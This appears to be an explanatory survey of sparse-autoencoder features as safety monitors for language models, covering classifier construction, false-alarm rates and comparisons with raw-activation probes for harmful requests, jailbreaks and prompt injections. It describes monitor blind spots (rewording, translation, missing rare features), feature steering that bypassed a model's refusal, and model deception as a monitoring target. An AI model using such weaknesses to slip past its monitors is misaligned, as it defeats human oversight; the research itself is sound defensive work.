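# Sparse features as monitors of language models, and whether they withstand adaptive attack

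## What is a sparse feature, and what would it mean to monitor a model with one?

A sparse feature is a number that measures how strongly one pattern is present in the internal activity of a language model. A small separate network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), computes thousands or millions of these numbers at once, and nearly all of them are zero for any one word. Researchers have matched many features to recognisable subjects, such as a famous bridge, a programming error or a fraudulent email. Such features might be useful as safety monitors. If a feature is active whenever a model is helping with fraud, a program that reads it could raise an alarm while the model is in use. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one of the method's first successes, listed monitoring a network for a specific feature among the things that a good decomposition into features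 would allow.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. Later layers use this vector, called the activation, to predict the next token.

Reading such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. In a small one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An alarm on that neuron could not distinguish between them.

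The usual explanation is superposition. A space of *d* dimensions can fit only *d* directions at exact right angles, but many more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept makes others look slightly present too. This interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because two overlapping concepts seldom appear together.

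In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two and let their directions overlap. They warned that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, so superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though most work on SAEs assumes it.

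### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are overlapping directions, then reading an activation means finding the few directions that add up to it. An SAE does this approximately. Let h be the activation, a vector of *d* numbers. In the notation of Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, an encoder turns h into a code z with *F* entries, where *F* is much larger than *d*, and a decoder turns the code back into an estimate of the activation:

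z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ sets most entries of the code z to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is one sparse feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The reconstruction ĥ is thus a fixed offset plus a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

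Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. It processes a very large number of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues), and training adjusts its weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the code, weighted by the constant λ. Raising a feature's value by one unit adds λ to the loss, so training leaves the feature active only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. A small λ gives an accurate reconstruction but leaves so many features active that people find the code hard to read, while a large λ leaves almost none active and gives a poor reconstruction.

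*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still states the formula in the same form. One variant, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest entries of the code. "Sparse" always describes the code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the activation itself remains a dense vector.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

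Up to 35% of the variance lay outside the features, so a monitor that reads only features would miss it. Rare concepts may also lack features of their own. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. They estimated that an SAE would need around a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Many of the harms developers most want to catch are presumably rare in ordinary text. A combination of broader features may still identify them, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but the monitor then has to find the right combination.

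### Why a label is a hypothesis

The features in an SAE come without names. Templeton and colleagues labelled entry 15,460,472 in the largest of their three SAEs "scam emails" after looking at the texts on which it fired most strongly.

People cannot interpret millions of features by hand, so language models do most of this work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text, showed a language model 40 short passages on which a given feature was active, and asked it to describe the feature. They then tested the description by having another model use it to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. They put the cost of writing the descriptions at $200 per million features. Descriptions based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were specific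 but missed much of what it responded to, while descriptions based on its whole range of activation were sometimes too broad to be informative.

Even a careful label is based on texts where the feature fired, so it doesn't show how often the feature fails to fire on texts where it should. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give the example of a feature for "harmful requests" whose top texts may all be harmful requests, though it may still fail to fire on many others. They had a language model write new passages resembling a feature's activating texts, and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features in a large SAE for the open model Gemma 2 2B that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor test passages do not explain these failures, since human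 raters who did not know which passages were which judged 79% of the missed ones indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

Eighty-two out of 1,347 is about 6%. That figure does not cover the rare features that might matter most to a monitor, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that fired too rarely to supply enough examples. One known cause of a feature failing to fire when it should is absorption. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on a passage about algebra because a narrower algebra feature fires instead.

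Labels are also coarse. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found only 235 distinct labels among 722 features that human experts had annotated, and 101 of those features were labeled "plural nouns". Automatic labels can be wrong, too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) looked at the apparent mistakes of a model trained to describe features and traced 43.5% of them to low-quality automatic labels in the reference answers.

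Researchers can also test a label without reading more texts, by changing the feature and observing how the model's behavior changes. Templeton and colleagues held the scam-email feature at an artificially high value, and Claude 3 Sonnet could then write a scam email that its training would ordinarily have led it to refuse. When they did the same with a feature for unsafe code, the model wrote a program with a memory error that it otherwise avoided. The features therefore influence what the model does, rather than only correlating with certain words.

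A feature can track a subject without tracking whether anyone is doing harm, so finding one does not yet provide an alarm. The unsafe-code feature also fired on images of people bypassing security measures, and a feature for software backdoors fired on discussions of backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras. Such features could fire on a security course as well as on an intrusion, since both involve much the same subjects. Templeton and colleagues stated that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

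### What a monitor looks for

Features can be used in safety work before or after a model's release. Red-teaming happens mostly before release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In practice, people often use the term only for attempts to provoke bad output through prompts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology objects in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* that this usage is narrower than the term's meaning in cybersecurity, and closer to stress testing.

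Deployment monitoring means checking a model's real traffic, as it happens or soon afterwards, and acting on what is found, for example by blocking a reply or passing the exchange to a person. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes it as one layer of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards at several stages so that the failure of any one does less damage. A monitor used this way has to catch some of what the other layers let through, but it doesn't have to catch everything.

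Different monitors are meant to catch different things, and discussions of monitoring often conflate them. One is misuse, where a user asks the model for help with something harmful. The evidence is in the request and the reply, and the user is the adversary.

In a prompt injection, by contrast, the user may be innocent. A third party plants hostile instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. The instructions need not concern a harmful subject. Forwarding a document is a routine office task, but an instruction to do it is an attack when it comes from someone with no authority to give it. Nothing in that instruction should activate a feature for dangerous topics.

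The remaining case is misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving its user or acting outside its task when nobody asked it to. A feature's label can be badly misleading here. Claude 3 Sonnet has features for secrecy, manipulation and biding time, but Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model summarising a spy novel would presumably activate several of these features without being dishonest. Labelled examples of real misconduct are also harder to get than examples of harmful requests, which researchers can simply write. For these reasons, a good result on misuse is weak evidence about the other two.

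### How often the alarm is wrong

A monitor scores each exchange, meaning a user's input and the model's reply. With a single feature, the score might be the highest value the feature reaches in the exchange. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every exchange that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives.

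Researchers often summarize the whole trade-off with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

None of these figures gives the chance that a particular alarm is true, because that also depends on how common harm is. Suppose that a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, that 100 of them are harmful, and that the monitor catches 90, a miss rate of 10%. The false-positive rate then decides almost everything:

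| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a reviewer would read more than a hundred flagged exchanges for each real case, and a system that blocked every flagged exchange would block about 10,000 harmless ones. At 0.05%, about five in six flags would still be false.

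The AUROC can hide this difference. If the monitors in the first two rows give only a yes or a no, their AUROCs are nearly equal, at 0.945 and 0.950, but an alarm from the second is about seventeen times as likely to be true. When harm is rare, the useful figure is the miss rate at a stated, very low false-positive rate.

That miss rate is an average over the harmful exchanges the testers collected, so it may not show how well the monitor works against someone trying to avoid it. An attacker may look for the 10% that it misses, or create new cases of the same kind. The attacker may also know how the monitor works, which makes the attack adaptive. There is reason for concern even without an attacker. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in TopK SAEs, rarer features are easier to dislodge by rewording a text without changing its meaning.

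## How is a monitor built from sparse features?

A feature-based monitor is a small classifier attached to a language model. While the model processes an exchange, the monitor takes the activations at one layer, runs them through an SAE's encoder, condenses the results into one list of numbers for the whole exchange, and turns that list into a score. The builder chooses how to do each step, and several of these choices greatly affect accuracy.

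### Model, layer and SAE

The obvious model to monitor is the one that answers users, since it already computes the activations. The layer is harder to choose. Early layers mostly represent individual words and the last ones are close to the predicted next token, so many builders start in the middle. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) treats the layer as a setting to tune and compares classifiers trained at different depths. Sometimes the available SAEs determine the layer. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, takes raw activations from the model's final layer but sparse features from four layers earlier, the deepest layer with a ready-made SAE.

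Builders reuse existing SAEs because training one is expensive. The SAE in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* was trained on 136 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on 7.7 billion more. Builders who train their own can choose the training text, which matters when the harm they want to detect is so rare in ordinary text that a general-purpose SAE may have no feature for it.

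### Labelled exchanges

The builder next needs examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, though not necessarily many. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. It groups exact and near duplicates before splitting the prompts into training and test sets, so that no test prompt has a close copy in the training data. Otherwise a classifier could score well by memorising its training examples.

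If the harmful examples come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, the classifier can learn to tell the collections apart by length or house style and still appear to detect harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that sparse features are also susceptible to such shortcuts, even though they are interpretable. One way to check for this is to leave a whole collection out of training and test the classifier on it. It also helps to include harmless examples on the same subject as the harmful ones, such as a customer asking whether an email from her bank is genuine.

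### From many tokens to one list

The encoder produces a full set of features for every token. With an SAE of a million features, an exchange of 200 tokens yields 200 lists of a million numbers, almost all of them zero. The monitor doesn't need the decoder unless it also uses the reconstruction. If the SAE uses ReLU, each feature depends only on its own row of W_enc, so once the builder has chosen 20 features, the monitor has to compute only those 20. A TopK SAE doesn't allow this, because finding the *k* largest entries requires computing all of them.

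Exchanges differ in length, but the classifier takes a list of fixed length, so the builder pools the features over tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only the features at the final token. The activation there can reflect the whole request, because a language model carries information forward from earlier tokens. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses the last token of the user's message, just before the model's reply begins. Max pooling keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the exchange. A builder can also average the features, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does over up to 64 tokens in its tests on ordinary text classification.

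Suppose a feature fires on one token of a 200-token request, with a value of 5. Its maximum is 5 and its mean is 0.025, so averaging nearly erases the signal from a short but important passage. Taking the maximum, or max pooling, preserves that signal but also preserves every misfire. If a feature misfires on one harmless token in a thousand, independently each time, it will misfire at least once in 18% of harmless 200-token exchanges and 86% of harmless 2,000-token exchanges. Developers should therefore set the threshold of a max-pooling monitor using exchanges about as long as those it will monitor.

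The pooled values also need rescaling. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the maximum values of raw features span several orders of magnitude, so a penalty on the classifier's weights would affect some features much more than others. It therefore divides each feature by its root-mean-square over the training texts, without subtracting the mean, so that zeros stay zero. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced each feature to a binary value and found that this worked as well as conventional feature selection, or better.

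### Choosing the features

The simplest monitor uses a few features picked by hand. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) picks features this way, though to reduce toxicity rather than detect it. It runs a list of abusive terms through the SAE and collects the five features that fire most strongly and the ten that fire on the most terms. Someone then reads the features' automatic labels and discards the irrelevant features, which leaves three to eight per layer for each method. This needs hardly any data, but it relies on the labels and favours features for abusive words over features for abusive intent.

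Labelled examples allow features to be chosen more systematically. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs as development tools for the Qwen language models, selects features that fire much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. It uses them as a classification rule without interpreting them first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature fired reduces uncertainty about the class. It then trains a classifier on the 1, 20 or 100 highest-ranked features.

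That classifier is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each pooled feature xᵢ by a learned weight wᵢ, adds a constant b called the bias, and converts the sum *s*, known as the logit, into a number between 0 and 1:

s = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

With a million features and 1,800 examples, such a classifier could fit its training data perfectly through chance correlations. Builders therefore add an L1 penalty, λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|, to the training loss. This sets most of the classifier's weights to zero, much as the similar penalty in an SAE does to the code. To understand the monitor, a person has to read only the features with non-zero weights.

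When two features nearly always fire together, a pure L1 penalty can keep one and drop the other somewhat arbitrarily. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses an elastic net, which adds a small penalty on the squared weights that tends to spread the weight across such features. It picks λ by AUROC on validation prompts, and when several values of λ give AUROCs within 0.002 of each other, it takes the one that keeps the fewest features.

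### An invented fraud monitor

Consider a monitor with three features, each scaled so that 1 is a typical strong firing. The first fires on text that impersonates a bank and has a weight of +3. The second fires on urgency and has a weight of +1. The third fires on the wording of school assignments, and its weight is −3 because most training examples with such wording were harmless. The bias is −2. If the monitor flags every request with a probability above 0.5, which is the same as a logit above 0, it behaves as follows:

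| Request | Bank | Urgency | School | Logit | Probability | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thank-you letter | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| An urgent note to a landlord | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | no |
| A message in a bank's name | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| An urgent message in a bank's name | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| The same, worded as a school assignment | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | no |

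An alarm on the bank feature alone would flag the last three requests, including the one from a teacher preparing a lesson about fraud. The learned weighting lets the teacher's request through. It would also let through any other request with the same wording, because the monitor has no information about why school assignments were mostly harmless in training.

A shallow decision tree replaces the weighted sum with a short series of tests. Here it might check whether the bank feature fired and, if it did, flag the request unless the school feature also fired. The tree and the weighted sum agree on these five requests, but they can differ when a feature fires weakly. With the bank feature at 0.5 and nothing else active, the logit is −0.5 and the weighted monitor does not flag the request. If urgency is also present, the logit rises to 0.5 and it does. A tree that tests only whether each feature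 fired at all flags the request in both cases. The weighted sum can combine several weak signs, but the tree is easier to check because a reviewer can read every path that leads to a flag.

### The threshold

The probability of 0.88 in the table assumes that half of all requests are fraudulent, because builders commonly train the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Under that assumption, a logit of 2 corresponds to odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of fraud. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, the same evidence gives odds of about 7.4 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.07%.

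So the builder has little reason to keep the threshold at 0.5. The usual method is to score harmless exchanges that were not used in training, decide what share of them the monitor may flag, and set the threshold to match. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* does this with its harmless validation prompts, allowing at most 5% to be flagged. That is a reasonable setting for comparing methods, but on a service with a million mostly harmless exchanges it would mean about 50,000 false alarms.

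Verifying a much lower false-positive rate takes much more harmless data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, an operator would have to see no false alarms in about 6,000 fresh harmless exchanges drawn at random from real traffic. The few hundred test prompts that many papers use cannot establish a rate this low, but harmless traffic is plentiful.

### Anthropic's classifier study

Much of the later work on feature-based monitors goes back to *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a short note that Anthropic published in 2024. (Dictionary learning is the broader name for methods like the SAE.) In the note, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments, described at a lab meeting.

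One study compared logistic regressions on sparse features, trained with an L1 penalty, against probes on raw activations, trained with an L2 penalty. Both classifiers took their input from the model's middle layer. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included several other synthetic collections and one written by people. The study used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The main comparison on Sonnet used an SAE with a million features.

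The choice of pooling method mattered a good deal. With max pooling, the features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic prompts in both language models. On the human-written prompts, reading only the last token worked better than max pooling in the small model, and raw activations did slightly better than the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, but they pointed out that max pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt, which makes it easier to overfit to quirks of synthetic text. They had found at least one such quirk, a feature for academic formatting that the classifier used as evidence of harmlessness.

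The SAE's training data also mattered. When Bricken and colleagues added extra biology text to it, the classifiers improved on every test set except, again, the human-written one. This may be partly because the extra text was synthetic, and features tuned to how a language model writes about biology may not suit how people ask about it.

A third choice is how to format the training text. Chat models train on dialogues with tags that mark who is speaking. Bricken and colleagues found that the text used to train the SAE and the classifier must follow the same format, and that adding the tags to the classifier's data raised performance noticeably. Raw-activation probes need the same consistency, so a comparison in which only one method gets the right format is weak evidence about features.

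The most encouraging result came from prompts in unfamiliar forms. Bricken and colleagues converted one of the synthetic test sets into other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. On these prompts the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. They also gave the example of a harmless question about recovery from pneumonia. Rewriting it in text-message shorthand changed the raw-activation probe's classification, but the feature classifier labelled both versions harmless.

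A plausible explanation is that a feature for a subject fires on that subject in any language, while a probe trained on English activations also picks up patterns specific to English. But translating a synthetic prompt changes only its form. The human-written prompts differ in content too, and the features had no advantage on them. That second test is closer to what a monitor will face with real users. In a later comparison, *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, features scored below raw activations on all four models.

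Bricken and colleagues also tried decision trees of depth five. These did worse than logistic regression, but trees trained on features beat trees trained on raw activations, as one would expect if single features correspond to meaningful concepts and single neurons mostly do not. A simplified tree of depth two used just three features, one of which fired on mentions of dangerous pathogens. Its cut-offs were all close to zero, so in effect its output depended only on which features had fired.

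### Adding back what the SAE leaves out

When features did worse than raw activations, Bricken and colleagues could close the gap with the SAE's residual, h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. They trained a separate logistic regression on the residual, added its predicted probability to the list of features, and fitted the main classifier on the extended list.

This fits the idea that the features omit something useful, but another result complicates it. A classifier on the residual alone did about as well as one on the features or on the full activation. If the features had captured most of what indicates harm, a classifier on what they left out should have done poorly.

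Bricken and colleagues did not investigate this, but they suggested shrinkage as a cause, and a simple case shows how it would work. Suppose that an activation consists of one feature's direction, of length 1, multiplied by a true strength *a*. The SAE chooses the value *z* that minimises (a − z)² + λz. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = a − λ/2, provided that *a* is larger than λ/2. The penalty λz makes the SAE underestimate every active feature by λ/2, and that amount of the feature's direction stays in the residual. A classifier on the residual can use it to tell which features fired. On this account, the residual contains traces of features the SAE did capture as well as whatever it missed, so the classifier's good performance doesn't show how much the SAE missed.

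The residual also has no labels, so when it contributes heavily to an alarm, a reviewer cannot find out why the monitor raised the alarm. Bricken and colleagues concluded that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be preferable where accuracy matters more than the particular benefits of features.

### ConceptGuard

A later monitor, *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), puts readability first by using explicit logical rules. It is an early version of the system they later called ConceptGuard. Aswal and Hudelot took 500 prompts from each of three public red-teaming collections and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as disguised, indirect questions. They then trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the activations that the rewritten prompts produced in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. These activations came from the attention output of the model's first block, where representations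 are still close to individual words.

The SAE was trained on only about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny by the standards of the field. That is about 800 tokens per prompt, so it presumably processed each prompt several times. Because all the prompts were harmful, the features could describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, but the training data contained no information about how they differ from harmless ones.

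Aswal and Hudelot then dropped every feature whose mean activation was 0.005 or less, which left 473. For each remaining feature, they took the 100 tokens on which it fired most strongly, measured how varied and meaningful those tokens were, and had GPT-4.1 label the feature "junk" or "rich". This gave 339 junk features and 134 rich ones. One junk feature fired on a single word in a stock opening phrase that all the prompts shared, and one rich feature fired on discussions of crime and law enforcement.

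Each rich feature fired strongly on several categories of harm, and 131 of the 134 fired strongly on the broad category of illegal and dangerous activities. Aswal and Hudelot attribute this to the large number of prompts in that category and to the SAE's failure to separate concepts completely.

The monitor counts a rich feature as on when it exceeds its average by a set number of standard deviations, and a rule sets how many features must be on to flag a prompt. Aswal and Hudelot tested the rules on 250 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset they had not used in training, and 250 everyday queries written by GPT-4.1. The table shows the best configuration they found for each rule, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. It also includes Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's language model for classifying unsafe content.

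| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any rich feature is on | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| All rich features are on | 0% | 0% |
| At least eight rich features are on at the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0% |

The eight-feature rule is sensible because each feature has several meanings, and eight firing together are less likely to have a harmless explanation than one firing alone. Aswal and Hudelot judged it the best overall because it had the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate. That criterion gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of misses. On a service where 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, the rule would catch about 79 of them and flag some 216,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 2,700 would be true. Llama Guard raised no false alarms on 250 harmless prompts,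 but with a sample that small its true rate could still be about 1%.

Aswal and Hudelot call their analysis a proof of concept, limited to a single point in the model's first block. They also note that some of the features they dropped for low activation might be useful.

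## Do sparse features detect harm better than simpler probes?

Aswal and Hudelot compared their rules with Llama Guard. A raw-activation probe on the same language model is a tougher baseline, because anyone who can run an SAE on a model's activations can also train a probe on them. In most published comparisons, the probe detects harm at least as well as sparse features, and sometimes much better. The clearest exception is a token-by-token filter for personal data.

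### Why the baseline matters

A linear probe needs one multiplication for each entry of an activation, or 2,304 per token in Gemma 2 2B. Running the encoder of an SAE with 16,384 features on the same activation takes about 38 million. A monitor that uses only a few features of a ReLU SAE avoids most of these multiplications, but someone still has to train the SAE first.

The probe also has access to more information. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they add no information and lose whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

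Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025) that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features might be less prone than a probe to learning accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. If so, it should outperform the probe on test prompts that differ from the training prompts, even if the probe does better on familiar ones.

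### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers trained on sparse features with classifiers trained on raw activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks. Most tasks had nothing to do with harm, such as telling whether a headline had made the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. For the sparse classifiers, they took the last-token activation from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, picked the 16 or 128 sparse features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier on raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

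When so many methods are compared, some SAE classifier will beat the baselines on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, by picking the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and then recorded its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE classifiers added. With up to 1,024 training examples, adding the SAE classifiers changed the choice to one of them on 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding them also did not help when training examples were scarce, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the examples. When some of the training labels were wrong, SAE features did not beat logistic regression on raw activations.

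Features also often did worse than raw activations on the eight tasks whose test prompts differed from the training prompts in language, style or difficulty. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, labelled as firing on mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Some features track a subject across languages and others track only an English phrase, and the label may not show which. Bricken and colleagues' better results on translated prompts may therefore not hold for other features.

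Kantamneni and colleagues also suspected that Bricken and colleagues had used too weak a baseline. Max pooling suits features, since each has a roughly fixed meaning. It suits raw activations badly, because a single entry has no fixed meaning and its highest value may come from an irrelevant token. A fairer baseline learns which tokens to attend to. With hₜ as the activation at token *t*, an attention-pooled probe learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

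s = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q · hᵤ)

In attention pooling, the vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what counts as evidence for the class. The choice of baseline changed the result considerably. Last-token SAE classifiers beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and max-pooled SAE classifiers beat the same baselines on 19.6%. When the baselines could also use attention pooling, the second figure fell to 8.7%.

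### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested whether probes could detect harmful intent, meaning that a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, whether or not the model complied. Of the 4,046 training prompts, the harmful ones came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts included a known jailbreak, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for an innocuous operation on it, such as counting its words. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts drew on other collections, two jailbreaks left out of training, and new innocuous operations.

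A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. No single SAE feature fit even the training prompts well. Classifiers using about 20 features were nearly perfect on in-distribution prompts but clearly worse on out-of-distribution ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made basic SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other groups' negative findings.

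*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a single-author preprint from 2026, extends the comparison to four open models and six datasets. It reports these AUROCs:

| Model | Probe on raw activations | Probe on sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The gap persisted with wider SAEs, at other layers and with nonlinear classifiers. A classifier given both the features and the raw activations achieved 88% to 106% of the raw probe's performance, so adding the features sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt performance. The Llama 3.1 8B score of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing. For a classifier with thousands of features, that may indicate a problem with the SAE or with how the test used it. Raw activations still scored higher in the other three rows,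 by 0.05 to 0.24.

### Prompt injections over long contexts

An agent may read a planted instruction long before it acts on it, so a monitor needs a signal that lasts. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each feature a memory instead:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the value of feature *j* at token *t*, and hⱼ(t) is a running average of its values so far (not an activation). The SAE learns a separate λⱼ for each feature during training. A feature with λⱼ near 0 responds only to the current token, while one with λⱼ near 1 changes slowly.

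Luo and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of a Llama 3.3 70B agent in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing prompt injections. They used only failed attacks, so that no monitor could score well just by detecting a stolen file or a fraudulent payment. They ran each record through Gemma 2 2B, trained classifiers at the end of the untrusted text, and applied them unchanged up to 350 tokens later. At the original position, the fast features and the ordinary SAEs reached 94.0% to 96.7% accuracy. Their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slowest 1% of the persistent features stayed informative.

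Memory alone may not explain this. One slow feature that Luo and colleagues describe has λ = 0.918, so its average loses half its value in about eight tokens and practically all of it in 350. Unless the signal comes mostly from much slower features, later tokens must keep renewing it.

Luo and colleagues claim an advantage only over other sparse features. They also trained a probe on the raw activation at a single token, but their injection test did not include a probe on a running average of raw activations, which would be the closest comparison for a running average of features. Another of their experiments, in which a classifier had to identify the current subject of a text, suggests that simple averaging can work well. Applying one fixed average, with λ = 0.9, to all the features of an ordinary SAE gave an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the full set of persistent features. When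 the classifier could use only 1% of the features, the persistent SAE did better, at 0.80 against 0.64. That makes it attractive for a compact, readable monitor, but it has not yet been shown to outperform a well-built probe on raw activations.

### Does reconstruction discard the signal?

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* attributes the gap to the SAE's training objective. When an SAE omits a direction, its reconstruction error rises by the variance of the activations along that direction. Suppose a direction carries 0.1% of the total variance, and harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves along it with means four standard deviations apart. A probe on that direction alone would have an AUROC of 0.998. Yet omitting the direction would add only 0.1% of the total variance to the reconstruction error, which could easily be less than the sparsity penalty for representing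 it.

As evidence, the preprint analyzes the directions related to safety. One of them accounts for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction and 58% in the residual. The SAE evidently reconstructs that direction badly, but the analysis doesn't show how much of the detection gap is due to the poor reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues ran a more direct test by training a linear probe on the reconstruction ĥ, which gave the probe everything the SAE had retained without limiting it to a few features. On familiar prompts, this probe scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations, and on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower. So the SAE discarded some useful information, and the loss mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. But 0.048 is small compared with most of the gaps in the table above, although those come from other models and SAEs.

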